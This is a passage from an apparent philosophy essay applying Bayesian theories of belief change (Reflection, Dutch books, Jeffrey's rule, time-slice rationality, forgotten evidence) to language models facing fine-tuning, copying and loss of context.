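Suppose that in case B the developers cancel the fine-tuning after the system has sold its ticket. The system violated Reflection while it expected the change, but its credence stays at 0.6 and it never buys the ticket back. It gains $0.60 if H is false, so expecting to reach 0.95 didn't guarantee a loss. If the fine-tuning goes ahead, the loss is certain, but it is caused by the move to 0.95, which conditionalization doesn't allow. Briggs treats violating Reflection as suspecting that one will fail to conditionalize, which is no fault when the suspicion is well founded. People who think that someone may force-feed them the drug ought to doubt their later selves, and the system in case B has at least as much reason to doubt its own.

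Rescorla agrees that the self-doubting reasoner is not incoherent but rejects Briggs's test, following an objection by Anna Mahtani. Even if Reflection is restricted to reasoners who will be certain, and correct, about what their later credence is, the drug-taker could easily be one of them, and the drug would still be no evidence that they can fly. But Briggs's test classifies the drug-taker as incoherent, because it considers only worlds in which whatever the reasoner becomes certain of is true, and the bets lose money in all of those worlds.

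The standard betting arguments assume that nobody becomes certain of a falsehood. Rescorla lets the reasoner and the bookmaker both become certain of the same falsehood. Any update rule other than conditionalization still exposes a reasoner to a sure loss, but reasoners who conditionalize, and whose credences obey the probability axioms, are safe even if they violate Reflection. For example, suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in H, given that its later credence in H will be 0.95. It then becomes certain that its credence is 0.95. If it conditionalizes on this, its credence in H will be 0.6. It is wrong about its own credence, but it refuses when the bookmaker offers to sell the ticket back for $0.95, so the bookmaker's scheme fails.

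*Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2023) gives a more general Dutch book argument, which covers many other kinds of update and includes Rescorla's argument as a special case. Van Fraassen replied to Rescorla in 2023 and defended some of the principles that Rescorla rejects.

Rescorla grants that there may be a good Dutch book argument against reasoners who cannot be wrong about their own credences, but he doubts that such reasoners exist. He had humans in mind, whose credences no bookmaker can read exactly. A developer can read a language model's next-word probabilities exactly, but that would matter only if those probabilities are the model's credences. Even then, the model itself may be wrong about them.

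Rescorla's guarantee doesn't protect the system whose developers may have checked the documents, because that system won't conditionalize. If the documents assert H, its credence in H will go to 0.95 when it should go to 0.86. A bookmaker who knows what the documents assert and how the system will react to them can exploit the 0.09 gap. If the bookmaker adds a side bet on what the documents assert, the system loses about $0.065 whatever they assert. The system can foresee all this, but the fault is in the update its developers are going to impose on it, not in its present credences.

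### A system that cannot judge its training data

The result in the example depended mostly on the probability of 0.75, which Distorted Reflection does not supply. Briggs admits in a note that D_r is defined only if the reasoner has a credence in H for every situation W, and that the reasoner must also know what those credences are. Elga separates the question of how far to trust an advisor from the question of what to do once that is settled, and answers only the second. He thinks the first is about as large as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis. A system that knows almost nothing about how its developers choose documents seems to have no numbers to put in the formula. The formula is an identity, so a gullible system and a paranoid one can both satisfy it.

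This is a fair complaint, but the simpler rules have the same problem, because each assumes a probability that the system never examines. In the example, matching the later credence amounts to assigning a probability of 0.92 to the developers having checked, and ignoring it amounts to assigning a probability of zero. A rough estimate can do better. If the system can say only that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.9, its credence in H, given a later credence of 0.95, should be between 0.67 and 0.94. That range is wide, but it excludes both 0.6 and 0.95, the credences that the simpler rules give.

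The adjustment can also go the other way. The example assumes that the developers would never choose documents because they are false, but researchers sometimes do that in experiments on implanted beliefs. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.25 to the documents having been checked, 0.25 to their asserting H whether or not it is true, and 0.5 to their asserting H only if it is false. Of the hundred possibilities, the documents then assert H in 30 where it is true and 30 where it is false. Learning that its credence will end at 0.95 should therefore lower the system's current credence to 0.5.

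The system in case B may not know why its developers chose the documents, but it knows which way they will shift its beliefs, so it can't assume that its errors will cancel out. Briggs discusses a character who can, Rational Joe, invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe has no idea how his judgment will fail. He thinks he is as likely to underrate his evidence as to overrate it, so his expected distortion is zero and he satisfies Reflection. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence, since it comes from Joe's ignorance about his errors and not from confidence in his judgment.

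Elga's account of disagreement suggests making the estimate before thinking the question through, by judging how likely an advisor is to answer it correctly under the circumstances. Suppose you were already 80 percent confident that if you and a friend disagreed in hot weather, the friend would be wrong. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident that the friend is wrong. In training, the system would ask how often documents of this sort, from these developers and on this kind of subject, have turned out to be right, leaving aside its own opinion of H. Otherwise it could rate the documents as unreliable because they contradict its opinion, and then use that rating to dismiss them.

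However, the estimate also came from training. If earlier documents contained praise for the developers' checking, the system's estimate may be 0.9 whether or not they check anything. The system can't reason independently of its training to find out, but it may be able to read records of where the documents came from and who verified them. Those records help only if they would have been different had nobody checked.

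## Belief changes that come with no statable evidence

Conditionalization requires a proposition E that the reasoner has learned, and Briggs's formula for expected distortion requires a list of the bodies of evidence the reasoner might have. Gradient training, the usual way of training a language model, supplies neither. At each step, software measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text and changes the weights slightly, so that the model would have predicted the text better. Over thousands of steps, the model's credence in H may rise from 0.6 to 0.75 without the model ever receiving a proposition E and becoming certain of it. Case A avoided this problem by assuming that training on a test result works like learning the result.

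The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the standard picture leaves no room for doubts about the evidence E, which is a strong assumption even for human perception. It treats the reasoner as perfectly sensitive to some part of the world, certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false.

### Jeffrey's rule

*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) develops Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, which treats conditionalization as one way to learn among many. Jeffrey objected to the philosopher C. I. Lewis's dictum "No probability without certainty", which rested on the idea that people must update by conditionalizing on their evidence. Someone who looks at a cloth in dim light may become 80 percent sure that it is red without becoming certain of any sentence about the cloth, the light or their own eyes that would justify exactly 80 percent.

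Jeffrey's best-known contribution covers the mildest departure from conditionalization. Suppose the system in case A sees the test result only in a blurred scan. Its credence that the test is positive rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and it isn't certain of anything new. Its credences in H given a positive and a negative result are still 0.8 and 0.3. Jeffrey's rule takes the average of those two figures, weighted by the new credences in the two results:

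0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

If the scan were perfectly clear, the weights would be 1 and 0 and the answer would be 0.8, as under conditionalization.

The rule assumes that the figures 0.8 and 0.3 don't change, which philosophers call rigidity. Skyrms shows when a betting argument supports the rule. Suppose the system will learn the true result the day after tomorrow, so that its credence in H will then be either 0.8 or 0.3. The argument requires that everything the system learns before then bears on H only through the test. To be safe from a Dutch book, its credence in H tomorrow must then be the average of 0.8 and 0.3, weighted by its credence in each result. If it is 0.9 sure of a positive result, its credence in H must be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

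Fine-tuning could easily break that assumption, since a run that makes the system more confident of a positive result may also change how much it trusts such tests. Rigidity can also fail for good reasons. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues against rigid updating when a reasoner learns that E is true and simultaneously changes its view of what made E true. For instance, a system might learn that the test was positive from a memo about contaminated samples. It should then stop treating a positive result as a reason for a credence of 0.8 in H.

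Jeffrey's rule also does nothing to justify the 0.9. If the developers' fine-tuning would have taken the credence in a positive result to 0.9 whatever the scan showed, the system could follow the rule and still have its beliefs distorted. As Skyrms notes, a reasoner can keep both conditional credences fixed and still violate the martingale property. For the blurred scan to satisfy that property, the system must have thought beforehand that its credence might fall. For example, it could have assigned a probability of 0.6 to the scan taking its credence in a positive result to 0.9, and 0.4 to the scan taking it to 0.15. Its credence in H would then end at 0.75 or 0.375, and the average weighted by those probabilities is 0.6, the same as its credence in H before the scan.

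### Virtual evidence

Bayesians are reluctant to move a credence to 90 percent with no explanation. Demski, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a long post on radical probabilism in 2020, finds it more intuitive to describe the same change by acting as if there had been some evidence and stating only how strong it was. This method is called virtual evidence, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic reasoning, had recommended it over Jeffrey's rule.

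The system can measure the strength of the evidence without saying what the evidence was, by dividing the new odds by the old. Before the scan, the odds of a positive result were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. At a probability of 0.9, they are 9 to 1, which is six times as high. So the scan had the same effect as evidence that is six times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative.

This matters when there is more than one source. If a second, independent scan has the same force, the odds rise to 54 to 1, a credence of about 0.98. Had the system recorded the first scan only as an instruction to set its credence to 0.9, repeating the instruction would have changed nothing. Jeffrey's rule can also give different answers depending on which of two related propositions the reasoner updates on first, whereas ratios multiply to the same result in any order.

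Demski illustrates this with an artefact that might have been made on Earth or by aliens. Its owner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Earth. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist who studies the object's style favours aliens by 2 to 1. Multiplying gives 3 × 4 × ½, or 6 to 1 in favour of Earth, though the owner understands neither expert's reasons. The method requires the two opinions to be independent. It is unclear what independence means when the evidence isn't a proposition to which the owner assigns a probability, although Pearl argued that people can judge independence more easily than rigidity. For a system that goes through two fine-tuning runs on overlapping sets of documents, multiplying the ratios would count the shared documents twice.

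A system that knew its credences before and after a training run could always calculate a likelihood ratio from them. But the ratio would only measure how far the credence moved, and it would be the same if the change were the result of damage. Demski accepts something close to this. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the reasoner decides how likely the evidence was on each hypothesis and then calculates the change in credence. With virtual evidence, the likelihoods come from elsewhere, and Bayes's theorem only describes a change that has already happened.

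### Doing without a fixed update rule

Jeffrey went further and gave up rigidity too. Demski calls the resulting changes "fluid". The new credences can be almost anything, except that a single change may not raise a credence from zero. Demski admits that he wouldn't find this very interesting if all the examples were about looking at cloth in dim light, but he is persuaded by the fact that people and machines also change their minds by thinking for longer. A reasoner might apply a rough check to a large number and conclude that it is very probably prime, with no new observation to conditionalize on.

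His post includes an invented dialogue in which a traditional Bayesian complains that nobody would build an AI system this way, because whatever produces the machine's updates must follow a formula, and a formula is predictable. The imagined Jeffrey answers that the betting argument for conditionalization applies only to reasoners who know how they will update. A reasoner may run on a fixed program and still be unable to tell what the program will conclude until it has run. A model about to be trained seems to be in that position, since even its developers usually have to run the training to see its effects. Michael Goldstein, a statistician whom Huttegger quotes, argued in *The Prevision of a Prevision* that coherence limited what he could expect of changes in his beliefs, even if he could not describe how or why they would change.

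The radical probabilist therefore places requirements on the whole sequence of credences rather than giving a rule for each update. One requirement is the martingale property, which Skyrms derives without assuming any model of how beliefs change, so it still applies when beliefs don't change by conditionalization.

Credences must also eventually settle down. If a system's credence in H kept swinging above 0.7 and below 0.5 forever, a bookmaker could buy tickets on H from it at $0.50 and sell them back at $0.70, as often as they liked. Conditionalization doesn't always prevent this. In Demski's example, a coin is fair, but a reasoner is sure that it lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a credence of one half. The numbers of heads and tails will be level infinitely often. Each time, the reasoner's credences return to one half and the next toss moves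 them to one-third and two-thirds, so they never settle.

He also requires calibration. If things that the system considers 80 percent likely keep happening 90 percent of the time, it should notice this and raise such credences, even if it cannot explain why they were too low. Both requirements apply over the long run, so no single fine-tuning run could violate either.

### The martingale property as a test of learning

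A system facing one particular run must then rely mainly on the martingale property. The Ulysses and drug examples seemed to refute this property because following it would require people to adopt beliefs they had good reason to reject.

Huttegger thinks this misreads the purpose of a Dutch book. His 2013 defence of Reflection draws on Frank Ramsey, who treated the possibility of a sure loss as a symptom that a person values the same thing at two different prices. The symptom doesn't show which price is wrong or oblige the person to remove the inconsistency whatever the consequences. Ulysses expects the Sirens to make him irrational, and his credences violate Reflection because they correctly reflect that expectation. It doesn't follow that he should change what he believes on shore. But a reasoner that violates Reflection can't also think that it will form its later credences in an epistemically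 rational way.

Skyrms also held that Reflection identifies the cases of genuine learning. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) supports martingale principles for such learning on the same three grounds from which Huttegger derived Reflection.

So the inference runs in the opposite direction from the one the critics attacked. The system in case B should keep its present credence and conclude that, by its own current standards, the fine-tuning won't teach it anything about H that would justify changing that credence. This conclusion concerns only the epistemic quality of the belief change. Huttegger allows that accepting some epistemic damage for the sake of other goods can be rational, all things considered, and gives forgetting as an example.

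### Can any change pass as learning?

If learning needn't come with a statable proposition, it is hard to see what stops someone from calling any belief change learning. Huttegger raises this problem himself, and a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell makes it look worse. They showed that, with finitely many possibilities, we can represent any single move from one set of credences to another as conditionalization on some proposition in a larger space, unless the move gives positive credence to something that had zero credence. The reasoner needn't be able to express that proposition.

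The jump in case B can be described as a Bayesian update on an invented message, one that is certain to arrive if H is true and has a chance of about 0.08 of arriving if H is false. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the message arrives in the 60 where H is true and in about 3 of the 40 where H is false, so a system that conditionalized on its arrival would go from 0.6 to 0.95. We could explain the drug-taker's confidence about flying in the same way. Demski similarly observes that every update is a Bayesian update given the right virtual evidence, but concedes that there may be no point in looking at updates that way.

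Huttegger replies by considering all the credences the system might have ended up with. The invented message fails to arrive in about 37 out of a hundred possibilities. H is false in all of them, so the system's credence in H would fall to zero. Other messages would produce a smaller fall, but case B allows for no fall. Huttegger's theorem about conditionalization and Reflection therefore rules out case B, because it requires the present credences to be a weighted average of the possible later ones, with the same weights for every proposition. If only one set of later credences is possible, it must be the same as the present set.

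The condition applies even to machines that don't appear to conditionalize. Skyrms described an automaton whose credences shift in ways that match no proposition its engineer could name, although it may be conditionalizing at the level of machine language. Huttegger points out that this is possible only if the automaton's current credences equal the expected values of its future ones. The propositions invented to represent such shifts as conditionalization can also lie outside the reasoner's present concepts, which helps in applying the condition to a model about to study a subject it has no vocabulary for.

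A shift in credence can average out without being learning, however. The coin-toss system's credence in H goes from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, which averages 0.6, so if we look only at H, the theorem implies that there are propositions that would explain the shift. To detect the coin's influence, we have to include how the coin lands among the propositions we test. The system's present credence that H is true and the coin lands heads is 0.3. After the toss, that credence will be either 0.7 or zero, which averages 0.35 rather than 0.3, so the shift isn't learning. Including the proposition that the system's later credence in H is 0.7 would have the same effect, and the test then amounts to Reflection in its original form.

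### Applying the test to a training run

The following test extrapolates from the work of Jeffrey, Skyrms and Huttegger, who were not writing about gradient training. A system that can't state the evidence in a coming training run can still ask where its credence in H might end up and how likely H is to be true in each case. If it can think of only one end point, and that isn't its present credence, the run fails the test. If it can think of several, their average, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present credence, and the probability that H is true in each case must match the credence it would end up with.

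The system can't check that last condition by reading the documents if it has no access to them, and it probably couldn't interpret the weight changes. The most promising substitute seems to be the track record of the system's own later credences, rather than that of the documents. Suppose that earlier runs by the same developers moved its credence to about 0.9 on 200 questions that were later settled, and 180 of the answers agreed with it. The system would then have a reason to treat a credence of 0.9 after the next run as a good guide, even though it couldn't say what any of the runs had taught it. If only 130 had agreed, it should expect 0.9 to be too high, and its credence now, on the assumption that it will end up at 0.9, should be nearer to 0.65. People trust their eyes for much the same reason, though few could describe what the retina does.

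The same training run might pass the test on one subject and fail it on another. A system could reasonably expect to learn chemistry from documents that would also make it more confident that its developers had good intentions, whether or not they did. Huttegger's condition covers all the propositions together, so the run as a whole would not count as learning, but the system could still apply the test to the chemistry alone.

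A deeper worry is that the test relies on the system's own expectations. Demski writes that a radical probabilist trusts the output of what it regards as a sound process of thought, rather than whatever it happens to believe next, and would refuse a psychedelic pill that rearranged its beliefs. A reader asked how that followed from the axioms, and whether someone could have standards so loose that they trusted anything they came to believe. Demski replied that it didn't follow and that he was giving what he saw as the sensible interpretation. So a system that has already learned to trust every training run can pass the test each time, because it will always expect its later credences to be right.

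Calibration offers some protection here, since a system that keeps comparing its credences with what turns out to be true will find out if its trust was misplaced. The comparison requires answers from outside the training process, which may be plentiful for laboratory results or computer code. For a claim nobody can check, the system would have to rely on its track record in other subjects, and those may be the ones on which the developers had no reason to influence it.

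## Treating the later system as just another expert

Judging a training run by the record of the system's own later credences assumes that we can tell which later credences are its own. That is hard if developers have since replaced the model or run many copies of it at once. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), argues that it doesn't matter whether the credences are one's own. In his view, a person's stages at different times (their "time-slices") are rationally related just as different people are. A later self who knows more and reasons well therefore deserves the same deference as a stranger who knows as much and reasons as well.

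The view combines two claims. The first, synchronicity, is that what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what you believe at other times. Your past opinions can matter only through your present state of mind, for instance because you remember them. The second, impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own past and future opinions should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's opinions. Sarah Moss defended a similar view in 2015. In her version, whether someone is a rational person over time derives from whether their opinions and actions are rational at each moment.

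### One person enters, two come out

Hedden's main argument uses a science-fiction case. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporizes it and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

Suppose Lefty learns something new. Conditionalization tells her to update her old credences, but whether Pre's credences count as hers depends on whether she is the same person as Pre, which is disputed. If Lefty is a new person, she has no old credences, and conditionalization lets her start from any reasonable set. Hedden finds this absurd, because Lefty's evidence is enough to determine what she should believe. Reflection has the same problem when Pre considers future beliefs. If someone tells Pre in advance what Lefty and Righty will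 each think about quantum mechanics, she shouldn't have to work out whether she will be either of them before deciding how seriously to take their opinions.

A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and he doubts that anyone could write a formula for being bound to some degree by an earlier self. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, since it is not evidence about quantum mechanics.

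His other argument starts from internalism, the idea that being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective. Your current perspective consists of your present mental states, so facts about your past that have left no trace in those states can't affect what you should believe now. On this view, the system in case C is right to fall back to 0.6 once it has lost its test result.

### What replaces conditionalization and Reflection

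Hedden proposes replacing conditionalization with Synchronic Conditionalization, under which a reasoner should conditionalize the one rational set of prior credences on all the evidence it has now. This gives the same results as the ordinary rule as long as the reasoner never loses evidence.

He replaces Reflection with Expert Deference, a form of the expert principle in which an expert is anyone who has all of your evidence and more, and evaluates it rationally. The later system is an expert in case A. It isn't one in case B, because it will overreact to the documents, or in case C, because it will have less evidence than it has now. The principle applies equally to a weather forecaster and to your past self. If you believe that ten years ago you thought you were eating cereal, you should now think that you were eating cereal then.

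Hedden borrows Briggs and Weisberg's proof that the principle follows from the probability axioms. The proof assumes that you know which prior credences are rational and have them yourself, and that the expert's possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive. Hedden admits these assumptions are very strong. An example from Timothy Williamson shows what happens when the last one fails.

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely possibilities, and H is true in A and B but not in C. If A is actual, the later self's evidence will rule out only B, and if B is actual, it will rule out only A. In both cases the later credence in H will be 1/2. If C is actual, the evidence will rule out both A and B, and the later credence will be 0. The present credence is 2/3, so it is certain to fall. But a later credence of 1/2 would occur only if H were true, so given that later credence, the present one should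 be 1. Matching the later credence would therefore be a mistake, even though the later self has more evidence and responds to it properly. When its credence is 1/2, the later self could work out that H is true if it knew what evidence it had failed to receive, but it can't tell. A retrained model might well have this limitation, since it has no obvious way to list what training did and did not teach it. The same example is also a counterexample to Reflection, even after we exclude irrationality and lost evidence, so Hedden doesn't count it as a special problem for his own principle.

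### Copies, forks and new versions

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) notes that Derek Parfit's personal identity cases, such as fission, fusion and gradual replacement, have analogues in the forking, merging and updating of AI agents. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) says that a human self resists being cut up or copied, while the self of a language model confined to one conversation is like a piece of text or a computer program.

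The question of what counts as the same AI agent also arises in law and engineering. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They propose counting agents by their goals, so that a legal penalty affects whoever it needs to deter. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can have identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, even though only one is authorized to resume as the sole continuation of the original.

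These discussions are about memory, liability and authority, so applying Hedden's argument to them is an extrapolation, but it seems to carry over. None of the eighteen agents needs to know how many agents there are to decide what its evidence supports. Having the authority to continue doesn't make one copy more credible than another. When a new version replaces a model, the old model can estimate how much the new version will know and how well it will reason without deciding whether the old model will still exist.

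Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, shows that identity can make a difference to the numbers if we let it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug having erased Monday from her memory. On waking she can't tell which day it is, and has to decide how confident to be in heads. Call that credence h. If she wants the lowest expected total inaccuracy over all her wakings, she should minimize

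½ × (1 − h)² + ½ × 2h²

which gives 1/3, because an error under tails counts twice. If she wants the lowest expected average inaccuracy, the 2 disappears and the answer is 1/2.

Builes then changes the case so that, under tails, a perfect duplicate wakes on Tuesday instead of Beauty. The duplicate's errors are not Beauty's, so the total no longer counts anything twice, and minimizing it gives 1/2. Someone who minimizes the total therefore needs to know whether the same person wakes both times. Builes concludes that a time-slice theorist should minimize the average and say 1/2 in both cases. It may be unclear which case applies to a language model. Deleting a session's record and restarting from the same saved text looks like Sleeping Beauty, and starting a second instance from that text looks like the version with the duplicate, but the model may do the same computation in both.

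### Pooling what two instances have read

In case D, one instance has a credence of 0.8 after a positive result, and the other has a credence of 0.3 after a negative one. Neither is an expert for the other in Hedden's sense. But they share a prior of 0.6 and weigh evidence the same way, so each can infer from the other's credence which result the other read.

The first instance has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A negative result has a chance of 0.2 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false, so learning of one multiplies the odds by 2/7:

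4 × 2/7 = 8/7

That is a credence of 8/15, or about 0.53. The second instance reaches the same figure by starting from its own odds and updating on the positive result. The plain average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55, which is only slightly too high. The error would be larger if both had read positive results. The average would then be 0.8, but the correct figure would be about 0.91, because two independent positive results are stronger evidence than one.

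Multiplying the two instances' odds would be wrong in a different way, because both sets of odds already include the prior of 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. To count the prior only once, we have to divide by 1.5 for every instance after the first. Without this correction, the error grows with each copy, and seventeen instances that had read nothing would arrive at about 985 to 1 in favour of H.

As with virtual evidence, multiplying works only if the sources are independent. Hedden notes that if Alice and then Bob tell you H, Bob's word adds less once you learn he got it from Alice. Two instances that both reached 0.8 by reading the same run of the test should stay at 0.8.

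Before the two instances pool their opinions, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on H from the second for $0.30 and sell one to the first for $0.80. Their owner then loses $0.50 whether or not H is true. Neither instance has reasoned badly, but it is less clear whether the pair has, because a single agent that believes both a proposition and its negation is irrational, while two agents who disagree need not be. *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* considers puzzle cases in which we can't tell whether there is one agent or several. It concludes that there are far more agents than we might have thought, and that our purposes determine which ones deserve attention. On that approach, the owner has good reason to assess the pair, and a user talking to one instance has good reason to assess that instance.

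### Losses that each self can foresee

Hedden gives much the same answer to the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and Reflection. If the bookmaker in case B improves each deal by a cent in the system's favor, the system sells its ticket for $0.61 and buys it back for $0.94. Each self expects to gain a cent from its own deal, whatever the other self does, and would prefer the other to refuse, but the two deals together lose $0.33.

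This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Few people conclude that the prisoners must be irrational. Hedden thinks that a defender of the Dutch book argument merely assumes that stages of one person are different from two separate people. Unlike the prisoners, who don't care about each other, we care about our future selves, but that doesn't remove the conflict in the betting case, where the two selves have the same interests and disagree only about which bets will pay.

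This seems right about what the loss proves, but it doesn't mean the earlier self should ignore the loss. If the bookmaker will offer the second deal only to someone who has made the first, the system at 0.6 can save $0.33 by refusing to sell, without changing its credence in H.

### Opinions that swing without new evidence

A more worrying objection is that a theory with no rules linking a person's beliefs at different times seems to permit any amount of wavering. Hedden's own example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. If several opinions are reasonable on Frank's evidence, then under the theory he is reasonable at every moment, despite the constant switching.

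Hedden answers with Uniqueness, the thesis that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of opinion rational. On this view, at most one of Frank's opinions was rational, because his evidence hasn't changed, and physicists at a conference can rationally disagree only if they have different evidence. Hedden argues that evidence can't support the same proposition to two different degrees, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must regard their own opinions as partly an accident of where they started.

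*A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski, 2016) argues that even if Uniqueness is true, it prevents the swings only if the evidence stays the same. If Frank's evidence consists of what he believes or knows, it may change along with his opinions. If it consists only of his present experiences, there is too little of it to justify much. A language model's context would serve better as evidence than either, since the text stays the same while the model's opinion of it changes. But much of what a model has learned is in its weights, and retraining alters those.

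Podgorski also thinks that Hedden repeats the mistake in Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow moves, even though it doesn't move at any single instant. Similarly, present mental states could settle what you should believe at each instant while other norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. He imagines someone who gathers evidence and begins to reason from it, until lightning wipes the evidence from her mind. Elsewhere, lightning puts a stranger into the same state the first person had reached, and the stranger goes on to form the belief. Together, their successive mental states match those of one person reasoning well, but neither has formed a belief in response to evidence. Norms for processes also explain why continuity with Pre matters, because they concern causal connections between mental states.

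In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning, if they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single moment. Podgorski's distinction between reasoning and lightning doesn't settle much by itself for a system facing retraining, because the training documents cause the change in credence in both case A and case B. We still have to ask whether the change is a proper response to those documents.

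### What Uniqueness would demand of two models

Suppose two models from different developers read the same laboratory report, and one ends with a credence of 0.6 in H and the other with 0.75. Under Uniqueness, these credences could both be correct, because models trained on different data don't share their total evidence. Hedden makes the same point about juries in reply to Gideon Rosen's objection that jurors can disagree about a hard case without anyone being unreasonable. Jurors who have heard the same testimony still have different memories and background information, so their total evidence differs.

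To find a real conflict, we would have to give each model everything that the other had learned in training. If they still disagreed, Uniqueness would imply that at least one fell short of ideal rationality (which, Hedden stresses, is not the same as being crazy). Models trained on the same data from different random starting weights come closest to having the same information. But a model's weights don't store what it has learned separately from how it evaluates what it reads, so it is hard to see how anyone could give two models the same knowledge and then compare how they evaluate evidence.

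Hedden's preferred version of the thesis is even more demanding. He grants that there may be several acceptable ways to balance simplicity against explanatory power. If these give credences from 0.6 to 0.75, he thinks a rational reasoner should adopt the whole range, because choosing any one figure would go beyond the evidence. Both models' credences would then be too precise. Elga's argument, the main one against such imprecise credences, is another Dutch book argument that relies on bets at different times, so Hedden thinks he can reject it.

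Uniqueness also doesn't show which model is wrong. Hedden concedes that repeated attempts to pick out the rational prior with a few formal principles have failed, and he relies on less formal standards, such as favouring simpler hypotheses. A model comparing itself with its successor would have to apply those standards using its own judgment, which is itself in question. When the two disagree about the same documents, the earlier model can't tell from the disagreement alone whether its successor has improved.

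Hedden offers a fallback for those who reject Uniqueness. It allows more than one reasonable opinion but requires that, at any moment, a reasoner not be disposed to abandon its present credences for others. Frank would violate this requirement if he were disposed to waver, but a system whose developers are about to change its opinion need not, because it could be steady until the training began.

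## Keeping a belief after its evidence is lost

In case C, a positive test result has raised a system's credence in H from 0.6 to 0.8, and the system knows that its credence will return to 0.6 once the result drops out of its context. Reflection would require it to lower its credence to 0.6 now, while the result is still in its context.

That would be absurd, and Briggs's correction for distortion shows why. The later credence will be 0.2 lower than the system's present evidence supports, so the expected distortion is −0.2, and subtracting it from 0.6 gives 0.8. The system can stay at 0.8 while it can still read the result. It is much less clear what it should believe afterwards, and whether its earlier credence should still influence that belief.

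### Losing certainty without forgetting

Talbott's spaghetti dinner is a human example of this. The later self has forgotten the dinner and has a credence of 0.1 that it was spaghetti. That is reasonable, because about a tenth of the dinners this person has forgotten were spaghetti. But the earlier self can see the spaghetti on the plate, so it shouldn't be guided by that credence.

In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius published a stranger case, in which a traveller forgets nothing but still stops being certain of something. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide the traveller's route. If it lands heads, the traveller takes the mountain path and keeps all their memories. If it lands tails, the traveller goes by sea, and just before they arrive the guardians replace the traveller's memories of the voyage with memories of a journey through the mountains. The traveller knows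 about this arrangement from the start.

Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller's credence in heads is 0.5 before the toss and rises to 1 on the mountain path. On arrival, the traveller remembers the mountains vividly and accurately, but would have had memories just like these after coming by sea. The memories therefore don't seem to favour either route, and the credence returns to 0.5. Nobody has tampered with this traveller's memories, but the certainty is lost because the guardians would have given the traveller false ones if the coin had landed tails.

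Something similar could happen to a system that relies on a log. Suppose an operator overwrites every negative test result with a positive one and leaves positive results alone. A system that knows this and finds a positive result in the log should have a credence of 0.6, even if the entry is genuine and the system had a credence of 0.8 when it read that entry before the operator had access.

Conditionalization can't produce any of these drops in confidence, because a reasoner who follows it will always stay certain of the mountains or the spaghetti after becoming certain of them.

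### Starting again from an initial prior

One way out is to stop updating yesterday's credences. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines a family of rules that start instead from an "ur-prior", which stands for how the reasoner would respond to any body of evidence, before taking account of the evidence it actually has. If U is the ur-prior and E is everything the reasoner now has as evidence, then

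present credence in H = U(H | E)

Hedden's Synchronic Conditionalization is a version of this. In case C, E included the test result while the system could read it, so the rule gave 0.8. Once the system can no longer read the result, E is the same as before the test, and the rule gives 0.6. The rule also gives 0.1 for the dinner and 0.5 for Shangri-La, where E is the traveller's memories of the mountains plus the knowledge that the traveller would have them either way.

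Meacham attributes the difference between ordinary conditionalization and an ur-prior rule to their evidence and starting points. Ordinary conditionalization uses all the evidence the reasoner has ever received and starts from earlier credences, which still reflect evidence the reasoner has since forgotten. An ur-prior rule uses only current evidence and starts from a prior that no particular evidence has shaped.

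The same features matter when a reasoner has made a mistake. Suppose the system overreacted to its positive result and raised its credence to 0.9, and then reads a second, independent positive result. Conditionalizing from 0.9 multiplies its odds of 9 to 1 by 8/3 and gives a credence of 0.96, so the mistake carries over. Going back to the prior of 0.6 and updating on both results gives 0.91, the credence it would have had without the mistake.

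A defender of conditionalization can answer that the rule describes ideal reasoners, who never lose evidence and never update wrongly. Meacham thinks this reading is reasonable, but it gives no advice to anyone else. He also mentions a bolder answer, which he and Schwarz have both given elsewhere, that forgotten evidence should still count. On this view, that sounds wrong only to people who already assume that their present evidence determines what they should believe.

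That assumption has an awkward consequence of its own. *Forget and Forgive*, a 2015 article on forgotten evidence, discusses Joe, who has a view about the health benefits of coffee but no longer has his evidence for it. If his belief is now irrational, he shouldn't keep it, but he has no reason to revise it either. Some philosophers reply that he still has evidence, namely his background belief that his memory is generally reliable.

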